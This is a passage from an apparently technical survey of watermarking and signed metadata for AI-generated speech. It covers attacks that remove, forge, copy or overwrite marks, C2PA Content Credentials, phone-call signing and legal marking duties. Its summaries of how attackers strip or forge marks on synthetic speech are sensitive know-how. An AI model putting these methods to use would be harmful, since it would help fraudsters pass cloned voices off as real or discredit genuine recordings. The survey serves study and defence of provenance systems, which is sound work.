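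To avoid false alarms, a detector must leave most good answers unflagged. The attacker ends up with an almost random good answer, so the detector will probably not flag it. If the detector flags one good answer in 1,000, an attacker whose answer is completely random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught.

Zhang and colleagues address the possible objection that some requests allow few good answers, which leaves an attacker few alternatives to switch to. They argue that the watermark needs those alternatives too. If only one answer is acceptable, the generator has to give it with or without a watermark, so its choice of answer can't carry a hidden mark.

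### What the experiments showed

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks, using news articles written by Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above chance for the first watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the second and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack also worked on two image watermarks.

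Watermark removal looks less complete for text at the paper's threshold, a score of 1.645, which allows 5% false alarms. The first scheme's average score was just below this. If the scores had a standard deviation of about 1, the detector would still have flagged nearly half of the altered texts. But a 5% false alarm rate would be too high for most public detectors. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, the same assumption gives a detection rate of about 7%.

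Gesny and Giboulot later tried a simpler version on images, repeatedly rebuilding small patches with a neural network and judging quality by a numerical measure of distortion. Broken-Arrows had resisted detector queries much better than Videoseal, but it was no more secure against this attack when they allowed more distortion. A secret key seems to offer less protection against an attacker who rebuilds the content than against one who makes small adjustments to it.

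### Does speech meet the conditions?

Zhang and colleagues did not test audio, although they expected their argument to extend to it as models learned to handle sound.

Judging quality is the easiest condition to meet. An attacker can listen to the clip, and software can check whether the words are still intelligible and the voice still sounds like the same person. These checks are imperfect, but a fraudulent call doesn't need flawless audio.

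Speech can also be changed slightly without losing quality. A sentence can sound just as natural with a slightly longer pause, a different breath or new background noise. Neural codecs and speech generators can produce such variations.

It is harder to say whether these changes reach enough other good clips. They probably do for a mark hidden in the fine detail of the waveform, because some programs in the removal tests replaced most of that detail in a single pass.

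*SSTMark* puts its mark in the choice of words rather than in the sound. An attacker could alter the sound of a clip thousands of times without affecting the mark, because every version would have the same transcript. Removing it would require changing the wording, which would be easy for a fraudster who only needs a relative to send money, but much harder for someone who has to keep the clip's exact words.

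The theorem gives good reason to doubt any claim that an AI speech mark is impossible to remove. It doesn't show that removal is easy for every kind of mark, or that most people will attempt it. Zhang and colleagues say weak marks can still make misuse harder, keep generated material out of training data and track exact copies.

### When the attacker can change only so much

Twenty years earlier, Moulin and O'Sullivan's *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (2003) had reached a more encouraging result. It treats watermarking as a game in which the embedder may alter the host by a limited amount, and an attacker may then alter the marked version by another limited amount. The paper defines the hiding capacity as the number of hidden bits per sample that can still get through if both sides play as well as possible.

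For a host that behaves like noise, and for changes that are small compared with it, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂)

bits per sample, where D₁ is the average power of the embedder's changes and D₂ that of the attacker's. If both have the same limit, the capacity is half a bit per sample. It falls as the attacker's limit rises, but it doesn't reach zero while the formula applies.

Suppose a speech mark is 30 decibels below the voice and the attacker may add distortion up to 20 decibels below the voice, which is ten times the mark's power. The formula gives 0.069 bits per sample, or about 1,100 bits per second at 16,000 samples per second, compared with WavMark's 32. Real speech would carry less because it has pauses and its samples are not independent. Reaching the limit would also require ideal codes and long recordings. Even so, the mark's faintness alone doesn't explain why attackers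 can remove it.

Moulin and O'Sullivan also found that in some cases, including this one, the capacity is the same whether or not the decoder has the original recording. In principle, then, a public detector loses no capacity by receiving only the suspect clip. WashU's *Theory can help disable terrorists’ messages* quotes O'Sullivan explaining that the limit applies to both sides, since the hider can use it to work out how much can get through and the attacker can use it to work out how much can be blocked.

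### Why both results can be true

Moulin and O'Sullivan's theorem limits how far the attacked clip may be from the marked one, while Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires only that the attacked clip be equally good. The second condition is looser for speech, because two recordings of the same person saying the same sentence can sound equally convincing and have completely different waveforms.

The output of TraceableSpeech, which rebuilds speech with a neural codec, was measured earlier and differed from the original recording by almost as much power as the speech itself had. That is about 800 times the power of a mark 30 decibels below the voice, far outside the range where the simple formula works. An attacker allowed slightly more distortion could replace the whole clip with silence, which would erase every hidden bit.

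The number of marked clips the attacker can reach also differs. In Moulin and O'Sullivan's game, a good code keeps the message readable in almost every clip the attacker is likely to produce, because all of them are close to the marked original. A low false alarm rate doesn't help the attacker there, since it concerns audio that never had the mark. Zhang and colleagues' attacker can move among clips that have little to do with the original waveform, and the detector would not flag most of them.

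Which theorem is more relevant depends on what the attacker has to preserve. Someone copying a film soundtrack or a famous recording wants that particular performance, so a version with new voices or different playing would be useless. This case is closer to Moulin and O'Sullivan's game, and it may partly explain why Cinavia lasted for years. But a fraudster who clones a voice can accept any convincing version of the message.

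## Forged and overwritten marks

A fraudster who clones a voice wants to remove the AI company's mark. A politician caught on a genuine recording might want to add one, because many people will conclude that the recording is fake if a public detector finds a mark. *AudioMarkBench* adds that false marks could stop human creators from showing that their work is their own.

People had less reason to forge copy-control marks than they have to forge marks on AI speech. A false "copy never" mark on someone's home video would have annoyed the owner and gained the forger nothing. A mark on AI speech is evidence about whether something happened, so a forger could add one to a genuine recording to discredit it. In the earlier example of 100 human and 100 synthetic clips, 36 of the 37 flagged clips were synthetic, as were 64 of the 163 unflagged ones. Adding a mark to a genuine recording would raise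 its apparent chance of being synthetic from 39% to 97%. A forger could also put one company's mark on another's output, so that the wrong company was blamed for a harmful clip.

### Two owners for one work

In an ambiguity attack, a rival claims ownership of a marked work without changing it. *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997) raised the problem for images, and *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (Craver, Memon and colleagues, 1998) developed it.

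Normally, an owner keeps the unmarked original and publishes a marked copy. If a rival adds a second mark to that copy and claims ownership, an arbiter can ask both for their originals. The owner wins because the rival's "original" was made from the published copy and contains the owner's mark, while the owner's original contains neither mark.

Craver and colleagues showed that a rival can defeat this test with a counterfeit original and a matching counterfeit mark. The rival's mark then also seems to be in the true original, so each original appears to come from the other. They concluded that without rules for how people make marks, anyone could claim any watermarked image.

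Craver and colleagues proposed computing the mark from the original in a way that is hard to reverse. *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith, 2003) reports that other researchers later broke both of their proposed systems. False alarms are a more general weakness, because a rival who can produce valid marks freely can keep trying until the detector happens to find one in the disputed work. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, this would take about 1,000 attempts on average, so a detector that is good enough to screen uploads may produce too many false alarms to settle a dispute.

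Adelsbach and colleagues proposed that a trusted party sign every valid mark. They proved that this stops ambiguity attacks and the copying of marks, as long as nobody can forge the signatures and the attacker cannot ask the trusted party to sign anything.

### Marks carried to other recordings

Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000), in *Watermark copy attack*, estimated the mark in one image and copied it onto another without the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method. They reported that the attack was very effective against commercial and non-commercial schemes. Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues wrote that attacks on image watermarks could be adapted to audio.

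*KeyBound* tests whether watermarks on speech can be copied to other audio. The researchers took marks from marked clips, added them to unrelated audio, and counted how often the result passed both a check for a mark and a check of its message. AudioSeal's marks passed 59% of the time, Timbre's 23%, KeyBound's own 4%, and WavMark's never. KeyBound's embedder shapes each mark to fit the speech that carries it, and when the researchers removed this feature, every copied mark passed. The feature also lowers sound quality, from a PESQ score of 3.64 to 3.03.

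This test favoured the attacker, because each copied mark was the exact difference between a clip's marked and unmarked versions. SDMI's contestants had a similar advantage. Someone with only marked speech would have to estimate the mark, as Kutter and colleagues did, and would probably succeed less often. But even a 4% success rate could be a problem if a forger can try marks from many clips.

A forger may not need to separate the mark from its sound. Some shopping and advertising apps listen for beacons, short tones between 18 and 20 kilohertz that people can't normally hear. Unlike watermarks, beacons don't have to be embedded in other audio. Shopkick, for example, gives customers reward points when their phones pick up a tone played in a partner shop. Mavroudis, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Privacy and Security of the Ultrasound Ecosystem*, found that attackers could feed fake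 or copied beacons to these kinds of systems and distort the advertising profiles built from them.

Shopkick's beacons had no authentication, so a phone could not distinguish a recording from a tone played in the shop, although Shopkick's servers did check each visit before awarding points. To prevent replays, the beacon would have needed a signed message that included something that changes, such as the time, because a recording of a fixed message would copy its signature too.

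### Writing over a mark

A new mark can also replace the old one. In *Yours or Mine?* (AAAI 2026), Yao, Huang and colleagues tested this on AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark. They assumed that someone proves ownership by revealing a secret message, which an arbiter compares with the message the detector reads from the audio.

| What the attacker has | Owner's message changed | Attacker's message read correctly | Detector that reads it |
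|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's embedder | 99.8–100% | 100% | The owner's |
| The general design, used to train an imitation | 98.4–100% | 97.2–100% | The attacker's |
| No knowledge of the scheme; tries all three | Almost 100% | Not reported | – |
| No knowledge, but fewer than 10 queries to the owner's detector | 100% | Not reported | – |

A message counted as changed if even one bit was wrong, but usually many more were. When the attacker had the owner's embedder, about half of the old message's bits were wrong, the same as with guessing. The old message survived best in one set of tests on Timbre with imitation embedders, where between 36% and 41% of its bits were wrong on average. If 38% of the bits in a 16-bit message were wrong at random, an owner who allowed up to two errors would get a match only about 3% of the time.

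An attacker with only an imitation embedder has not forged the owner's mark, because the new message is readable by the attacker's own detector, not the owner's. Overwriting the mark this way destroys the owner's evidence and creates a rival claim, but it would not make a company's public detector attribute the clip to a customer of the attacker's choice. That would require the real embedder. A clip overwritten with the real embedder would probably still register as marked, so this kind of overwriting is better for shifting blame than for passing synthetic speech off as human.

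Yao and colleagues found that writing over a mark with a different scheme changed at most 0.06% of the old bits, so one clip can carry readable marks from several companies. This also explains why an attacker who knew nothing about the scheme succeeded only about 30% of the time after using one embedder, since one choice in three would be right. The near-certain success after using all three depends on the owner's scheme being among them, so we can infer little from it about SynthID's unpublished audio design.

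Using a detector to find the right scheme avoided the extra damage from adding three marks. The search took fewer than ten queries, so a limit of 50 or 100 checks a day would not stop it.

### Making a mark from scratch

AudioMarkBench shows that forging a mark is much harder than removing one. Twelve kinds of ordinary processing almost never made the three detectors flag unmarked speech. The exception was storing the sound with very few volume levels, which raised the false alarm rate above 20% but also damaged the sound.

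Attackers who could query a detector thousands of times could remove most of the marks with little harm to the sound, but they could forge marks only by spoiling the sound. Attackers with full access to the detector's internals could forge marks for every scheme and keep the sound quality good. Keeping the detector on a company's servers therefore seems to protect better against forgery than against removal.

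This effort is unnecessary when the embedder is public. In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AudioSeal's released embedder to create valid marks in all 30 attempts. AudioSeal worked as designed, but a mark from a program anyone can download does not identify who added it.

A false mark can also mislead a classifier that was never meant to look for marks. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) added Perth, the mark in Resemble AI's Chatterbox, to 100 genuine English clips. A commercial deepfake detector flagged 4 of the clips as fake without the mark and 13 with it. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of Chatterbox speech, so the detector had apparently learned to treat the mark as a sign of fake speech. False alarms rose to 10 with SilentCipher and 7 with AudioSeal, though increases that small could be chance.

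Müller and Debus confirmed this explanation by training two classifiers that differed only in whether the fake speech in their training data carried Perth. When they added the mark to genuine recordings, the classifier trained on marked fakes flagged 58% of them as fake, and the other flagged 0.3%. Training on real and fake speech, each with and without the mark, almost eliminated the effect. The vendor could therefore fix this problem without changing the watermark.

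### Experiments and real cases

All these results come from experiments, although some involved real products. Kutter and colleagues attacked commercial image watermarks, Mavroudis and colleagues examined apps that people were using, and Müller and Debus tested a detector already on sale. None of these studies documents anyone using a forged mark to discredit a genuine recording. AudioMarkBench's example of real harm, a robocall that imitated President Biden during the New Hampshire primary, required a cloned voice but no forged mark.

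The public record of removal is much clearer than that of forgery, and includes the free program that neutralised the DVD-Audio mark. Forgery may be rarer partly because it had little value until people began to treat marks as evidence of AI origin. The experiments can't show how often forgery happens, and a successful one might go unnoticed. Google's public detector is also so new that forgers have had little time to exploit trust in it.

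### What the defences leave open

A company can stop outsiders from adding marks at will by keeping its embedder secret. But someone with a marked clip may still be able to copy the mark, and someone who knows the general design may be able to overwrite the mark's message. If the embedder leaked, the company could switch to a new one, but would then have trouble showing which old marks were its own.

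Companies can also sign the payload with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Yang and colleagues embed a complete signature in the audio. With a 49-byte message and error correction, the payload comes to 1,160 bits. WavMark, at 32 bits per second, would need 36 seconds of audio to carry it, while their system needs just over four.

The signature remained valid in at least 98% of 1,905 ten-second speech clips after MP3 compression, filtering and other ordinary processing. The verifier rejected all 544,128 attempts to check a signature against the wrong key. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neural codecs and changes of speed or pitch can destroy the signature, and that an attacker can erase it with little loss of quality. The signature would be more useful to a broadcaster that wants to prove its recordings are genuine than to an AI company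 whose customers may want the mark removed.

A signature that covers only the message stays valid if someone moves the whole payload to another recording. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues' system has an optional mode that also signs a short description of the sound. The verifier recomputes the description from the clip and compares the two. It rejected all 195 payloads that the researchers managed to move to unrelated clips, and all 195 that they moved to the most similar clips they could find among 5,607. With no failures in 195 attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 2%. The comparison has to tolerate the small changes that compression makes, so it may also tolerate some small edits.

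KeyBound also ties the mark to the speech, but it scrambles the payload with a secret key instead of signing it. According to the paper, someone who has the embedder and a marked clip might be able to put the same scrambled bits into a new recording without learning the key.

A register of issued marks can hold more information than the sound can. *MerkleSpeech* (Ono, 2026) describes a scheme in which the company divides speech into two-second pieces and computes a fingerprint of each. It combines the fingerprints into a single short value using a structure called a Merkle tree, signs that value and publishes the record. The mark in each piece carries an identifier for the record. The tree lets someone check one piece without having the others. An hour of speech has 1,800 pieces, but checking one requires only about 11 extra values from the register.

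Ono's design gives two levels of assurance. The lower level requires the mark to point to a properly signed record, which a mark copied to another recording would also do. The higher level requires the sound's fingerprint to match the one in the record. That should expose a copied mark, but the fingerprint Ono used is so strict that ordinary processing can also make the check fail. A listener would then know that the sound had changed since the company registered it, but not whether the cause was forgery or compression.

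A register with reliable dates could help settle the ownership disputes that Craver and colleagues described, because it would show who registered a mark first. It would have to stay online for as long as anyone might want to check a clip.

### Real speech passed through a marking service

The simplest way to get an AI company's mark onto a genuine recording may be to have the company add it. If a speech company marks everything its noise-removal tool produces, someone could upload a real recording of a minister, download the cleaned version and publish it. A detector would then correctly find the company's mark, even though the minister really said those words.

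Nobody has forged anything here. If the mark means "this file came from our service", it is true, even if people misread it as "AI invented this speech". It would be false only if the company had told the public that it marks only generated speech. Some cases are less clear, such as when an enhancement program converts speech into tokens and generates it again, producing a synthetic waveform of words a person spoke.

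The defences above don't prevent this, because the company's own embedder adds the mark. Any signature is valid, the description matches the sound, and the register contains a proper record. Yang and colleagues say that a valid signature in their system shows who signed the message and that the message is intact, but not that the audio is authentic. Adelsbach and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the attacker cannot ask the trusted party for a signature, and a speech company will mark audio for any customer.

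The published clip may also raise the same problem as two rival originals. If marked and unmarked versions are both in circulation, the unmarked one may be the genuine recording, or it may be a synthetic clip whose mark someone removed. A detector would give the same results in both cases. Finding that the unmarked version appeared first would be evidence that it is genuine, but not proof, since a forger could have removed the mark before publishing anything.

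The company could reduce the confusion by storing in the mark what its tool did. Two bits can distinguish speech generated from text, speech converted from another voice, cleaned-up recordings and other edits, just as the DVD mark distinguished four copying rules. OpenAI's API already names the model for some clips, which might reveal that a customer had used an editing tool.

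## Signed metadata as a companion to watermarks

A watermark has room for only a brief note about how a file was made, but the file's metadata can record the tool, the date, the edits and the source recordings. Because anyone can fake ordinary metadata, Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and three other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. It publishes a standard for signing metadata, called Content Credentials, and the signed record is called a manifest. By C2PA's count, more than 6,000 members and affiliates now have working applications of the standard. A manifest is harder to forge than most speech watermarks, but it is much easier to lose.

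### How a manifest works

Suppose a speech company generates a ten-second clip and saves it as an MP3. Under the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, its software builds the manifest in five steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them lists actions, such as creating or editing, and can record that an AI model produced the sound.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the hashed data. This "hard binding" ties the manifest to one exact file.
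3. It lists the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds that key. It can also add a time-stamp from an independent service, to prove when the signature existed.
5. It stores the manifest in the file. In an MP3, the manifest goes into the same block of data as the title and artist.

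A verifier repeats the calculations to check that the signature fits the claim, that each assertion still has the hash listed in the claim, and that the file's hash matches the recorded one. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list and was valid when the company signed. If someone has changed a word in the manifest or a moment of the sound, one of the hashes will no longer match.

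The hash has to skip the part of the file that holds the manifest, and the signer may leave out other parts too. If the signer leaves out an ordinary title tag, someone could change it without breaking the credential. C2PA recommends covering such metadata where possible.

A valid manifest can still contain a false statement, because credentials show only whether the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer (C2PA, 2025). Since 2024, C2PA's trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, so the signature on a speech clip identifies the program that made it, not the person who typed the script. The program can include details that a user entered, but it lists them separately, and C2PA does not attribute them to the signer.

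If an editor shortens the clip, the editing program can write a new manifest and keep the old one inside it as an "ingredient". The program may remove some older assertions, for instance to protect someone's privacy, but it must record the removal and may not delete the list of actions or the hard binding.

C2PA announced version 2.3 of the standard in February 2026. Its supported audio formats are MP3, FLAC, WAV (including Broadcast Wave), AAC, ALAC and, for the first time, Ogg Vorbis. Opus is not on the list.

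### Metadata and watermarks compared

| | Signed metadata | Watermark on speech |
|---|---|---|
| How much it can hold | A detailed history of the file | Often only its own presence, or a few dozen bits |
| How hard it is to forge | The forger needs a trusted key, or a trusted program that will sign a false statement | Easy if the embedder is public, otherwise harder |
| How easily it is lost | Converting the file breaks it, and many uploads delete it | Most marks survive ordinary compression, but few survive denoising or low-bitrate neural codecs |
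| Loudspeaker or phone call | It never survives | It sometimes survives |
| What its absence shows | Almost nothing | Little |

The hard binding protects against the copying that troubles watermarks. Someone who moves a manifest to another recording gets a hash mismatch.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence "when present and silent when absent". *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that this weakens it as a deterrent, because a user can delete the metadata before posting a clip. To discourage this deletion, verifiers would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, and honest people would then have to sign everything.

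Whether it is fair to suspect an unsigned clip depends on how often manifests are lost by accident. Suppose a broadcaster signs all its interviews, and a forger circulates an equal number of unsigned fakes. If platforms delete the manifests from 80% of the genuine clips, then for every 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes, 80 genuine clips and all the fakes lack a manifest. An unsigned clip then has a 56% chance of being fake, up from 50% before anyone checked for a manifest. If platforms deleted only 5% of the manifests, the chance would be 95%.

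### The journey of one clip

A ten-second AI voice clip might leave the company's website with both a manifest and a watermark. Someone could then download it, send it through a messaging app, and play it aloud while another person records it on a phone.

The download is an exact copy, so it keeps both the watermark and the manifest. The manifest is more informative at this point, because a verifier can use it to confirm that nobody has changed the hashed data since the company signed it.

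If the messaging app passes the MP3 along unchanged, as an attachment, both the manifest and the watermark remain. If it compresses the sound again, the hard binding fails even if the app copies the manifest into the new file. An app that supports C2PA could sign a new manifest and include the old one as an ingredient. The watermark will probably survive ordinary compression, as most marks did in the removal tests.

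When a clip plays through a loudspeaker, the manifest stays behind with the file, but the watermark is still in the sound, though playback has begun to damage it.

The phone then makes a new file, in which the mark may be unreadable, as most marks were in Wen and colleagues' re-recording test. If the phone's recording app supports C2PA, it may also sign a new manifest stating that a microphone captured the sound. The statement would be true and the signature valid, even though the voice is synthetic. A listener who saw only the new manifest might trust the re-recording more than they would have trusted the original file.

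### Whether platforms keep credentials

The best recent test of platforms used images and videos. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated 17 files with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September. They looked for AI labels after 24 hours, then downloaded the posts where they could and checked which signals remained.

The platforms had removed most of the original signals. Those that survived were mainly ones that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read, including SynthID watermarks. One would expect this if platforms rewrite the file but leave most of the picture unchanged. TikTok consistently added its own signed metadata to downloads, and YouTube did so for some posts.

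A platform can also read a manifest and label the post before deleting the metadata. The four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%:

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

Two of the files carried only a visible watermark. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of the other files, so they missed about a third even when the file contained a machine-readable signal. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried C2PA metadata and TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee two months earlier.

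Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite a test from earlier in 2026, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of AI uploads. The difference may reflect real progress, but the two tests used different tools. The newer test used only one or two files per tool, so it can show that a platform misses signals but can't give a precise rate. Its results don't carry over directly to audio, though a program that discards metadata when converting a video could easily do the same to a voice clip.

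### Finding a lost manifest

If the company keeps a copy of the manifest online, a verifier can still find it from a damaged file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes combining the manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark carries an identifier, which the verifier reads from the sound and uses to retrieve the manifest from the online store. A fingerprint can also be used to find the manifest, without any mark in the audio. C2PA calls both links soft bindings, and Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* offers such a lookup for files marked with its TrustMark watermark.

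This fixes the most common failure, the loss of metadata in an upload. In the journey above, it could reconnect the phone recording with the company's original manifest if the identifier was still readable. But the recovered manifest would not match the new file's hash. The verifier would learn that the recording seems to contain a registered clip, but not what else someone had changed. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

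*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists five possible results when a verifier looks for a watermark linked to a stored manifest:

- It finds the mark, and the file matches the stored hash.
- It finds the mark, but the hash doesn't match.
- It finds the mark, but the store has no such manifest.
- It cannot complete the check because of an access error.
- It finds no mark.

Only the first result gives high confidence that the file is an exact copy.

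A soft binding works only if the watermark's message can be read. That message may be lost even when the mark is still detectable, as with AudioSeal after the DAC codec. A platform could then label the clip as synthetic but could not retrieve its manifest.

A 16-bit identifier can distinguish only 65,536 clips. A 32-bit identifier has about 4.3 billion possible values, but if the store holds a billion manifests, a badly misread identifier has a 23% chance of pointing to someone else's manifest. A longer identifier reduces that risk but makes each bit less reliable. The verifier can also compare the clip with a fingerprint in the stored record, as Ono's system does, and reject a poor match.

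Forgery is the other inherited weakness. A mark copied onto a different recording would lead a verifier to a genuine manifest for the wrong clip. An attacker may also be able to alter one recording until its fingerprint resembles another's. C2PA's guidance warns of these collisions and requires a hard binding in every manifest to guard against them.

### When the watermark and manifest disagree

A file can have a watermark from an AI generator and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes making such files from AI images without breaking any cryptography. The manifests described the images as edited and left out how they were made, which the standard allows. A person who checked only the manifest would see a properly signed edit and miss the watermark that identifies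 the image as AI-generated.

Nemecek and colleagues then checked both signals together and flagged any contradiction. This check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including some they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. That result suggests the true error rate for similar images is probably below 0.1%. But all the images came from one generator, had either one type of watermark or none, and underwent only mild processing. The researchers had also signed the manifests with their own certificate, so a verifier that accepts only C2PA's trust list would have treated them as untrusted. To pass that verifier, a forger would need a trusted program to sign the same incomplete history.

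The check would work less well for speech, because it can find a contradiction only if the watermark survives. If a detector finds 60% of the marks after processing, at least 40% of the contradictory clips will look like ordinary signed recordings.

A contradiction doesn't reveal which signal is misleading. Suppose a newsroom records a minister, removes the background noise with an AI company's tool that marks its output, and signs the result as an edited recording. The manifest is accurate and the watermark is genuine. A fraudster who generated the minister's voice and had an editing program sign it could produce the same pair of signals. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need more of the file's history, preferably the original recording with its own manifest. The sensible response is therefore to show both results and ask for that history, because a rule that always trusted the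 same signal would get one of these cases wrong.

### Failures of signing and trust

In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon Z6III camera to sign a picture it had not taken. The cryptography worked, but the signed claim about the picture's origin was false. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates. Such a revocation can also make honest users' genuine pictures fail verification.

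Time-stamps can limit such damage. If a thief steals a company's signing key in June, a trusted time-stamp can show that the company signed a clip in May. C2PA has also set up a conformance programme that tests products against security requirements and records a security level in each product's certificate. A verifier could use that level to trust a well-protected server more than an app on a laptop.

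*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a longer technical study, calls C2PA promising but warns against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Forgers would have the most reason to look for a weak signer in those uses. The standard of proof can be lower for labelling ordinary AI output, because most customers of a speech company have no reason to tamper with the manifest.

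### What speech companies attach in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI argued for using C2PA metadata and watermarks together. Its help page lists both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks for images, but only SynthID for audio. The company explains in general terms that different media formats preserve this information in different ways. File formats can't be the whole reason, since C2PA supports MP3, WAV and several others.

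Fletcher describes ElevenLabs as adding SynthID watermarks to its existing C2PA credentials, starting with speech generated by free users and expanding to all its audio over the following weeks. ElevenLabs would also like C2PA to approve SynthID as a soft binding, so that audio could regain lost credentials. Fletcher presents this as a possibility, so an ElevenLabs watermark may not lead a listener back to a manifest.

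In May, Resemble AI's *C2PA content credentials in watermark detection* (2026) announced that the company had become an approved C2PA issuer and that its detector could read credentials. In June, the company's *C2PA signing and SynthID detection* (2026) announced signing for watermarked output and detection of Google's mark. Neither notice gives the share of customers' clips that leave the service with a manifest.

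A manifest seems worth adding even if most platforms delete it. It doesn't affect sound quality, and it helps the people most likely to receive the original file, such as a newsroom dealing directly with a source. It is much less useful to someone who gets a suspicious voice message from a stranger.

### Signing a phone call

Telephone companies already sign calls, although they do it to verify numbers. In the United States and Canada they use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which is meant to stop people from displaying a number that isn't theirs. When a call begins, the caller's phone company creates a short record of the calling number, the number dialled and the time. It adds one of three ratings and signs the record:

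- A means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

The receiving company checks the signature and certificate, much as a C2PA verifier does, and may show the result on the phone's screen.

The signature covers the details of the call but not the sound. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice from a properly registered number can receive an A. A call from a real relative may arrive unsigned if it passes through older equipment that can't carry the signature. C2PA can now sign live video in short segments, including the soundtrack, but that method works only for streamed media in particular file formats, not for ordinary phone calls.

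The system also depends on phone companies giving honest ratings. In January 2024, the robocalls that imitated President Biden in New Hampshire displayed the number of someone who had not made them. According to the Federal Communications Commission, the phone company Lingo Telecom had given them the highest rating. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million to settle the case. An honest rating of B or C could have cast doubt on the number, but a phone would have to examine the sound itself to determine whether the voice was real.

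## Unmarked AI speech and the legal duty to mark

A phone that checked a caller's voice for a watermark would find one only if the program that made the voice had added it. ElevenLabs and OpenAI began adding the SynthID watermark to their audio only in the summer of 2026, shortly before laws in the European Union and California required AI companies to mark the audio they generate. People also make synthetic speech on their own computers with free software, and they may be able to switch the mark off.

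### Who marks speech, and since when

Google began marking music from its Lyria model in 2023, and Resemble AI released its watermarking software, Perth, as open source the same year. Ahmed (2026) writes in *The Watermark Can't Be Optional Anymore. So We Made It the Default* that Resemble AI rebuilt Perth in June 2026 to fix four known weaknesses, including to pitch changes and filtering. The company puts Perth's detection accuracy at close to 99.9%, but it gives no false-positive rate and does not list the processing it tested. That makes the figure hard to compare with Zhong and colleagues' results, in which the detector found 4% or less of Perth's marks after attacks that regenerated the speech.

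ElevenLabs began watermarking in June 2026 with text-to-speech clips made by free users, then added some paid features. It planned to cover all subscribers during July, along with its music, sound effects and dubbing. For part of the summer, a paying customer's clip might have had no mark even though the company had announced its watermark. OpenAI began marking what it calls "supported audio" from ChatGPT and its API on 31 July. It had used an earlier audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model.

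Chinese companies had a deadline a year earlier. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, the video app Douyin and others had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools for AI content.

The law seems to explain much of the timing. OpenAI introduced its audio marks two days before the European deadline, and in October it extended marking to text in the EU, expressly to comply with the AI Act. Ahmed also cites the deadline as a reason for Resemble AI's work.

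A list of companies doesn't show what share of synthetic speech carries a mark. The closest survey, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), found adequate watermarking in 19 of 50 widely used image generators (38%). Voice products may differ, and the survey came out more than a year before the European and Californian duties began, so it mainly indicates how many companies mark when they don't have to.

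A platform could detect marks on most synthetic clips and still miss the fraudulent ones. People who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid services that mark their output, so their clips are probably marked much less often than average. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 synthetic clips and 90% of them carry a readable mark. If 500 of the clips are fraudulent and all 500 came from generators that don't mark, the platform's detector will find 90,000 synthetic clips but none of the fraudulent ones.

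### Speech models that people run themselves

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's knowledge. Three open speech models from Resemble AI (Chatterbox, Chatterbox-Turbo and DramaBox) add the Perth watermark to their output by default.

Users can leave out such a mark. Müller and Debus built a test collection with these three models and three other open systems, Kyutai, Orpheus and Sesame CSM. They switched off the systems' built-in watermarking to compare each clip with and without marks they chose. Removing a mark afterwards usually lowers the quality of the speech, but skipping it does not, so a fraudster who can run an open model has little need for the removal attacks described earlier.

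A mark built into the model is harder to avoid. In Juvela's design, the codec's decoder produces sound that already contains the mark, so there is no separate marking step to skip. But Juvela kept the codec's tokens unchanged, so the original, unmarked decoder would still work in its place. To prevent that swap, developers would have to release only the marked version from the start.

Developers of downloadable models can't recall earlier versions. If a developer adds a mark next year, people can keep using the copies they downloaded this year. The developer also can't look up who made a clip, because it has no record of what people do with a downloaded model. By contrast, Fletcher says that ElevenLabs' systems are designed to trace audio back to the user who generated it.

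### How this differs from players without a detector

People who want to pass off synthetic speech as real can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output, just as film pirates could avoid Cinavia by choosing a player that didn't check for it. Both options remain after a rule takes effect, because people keep their old players and models.

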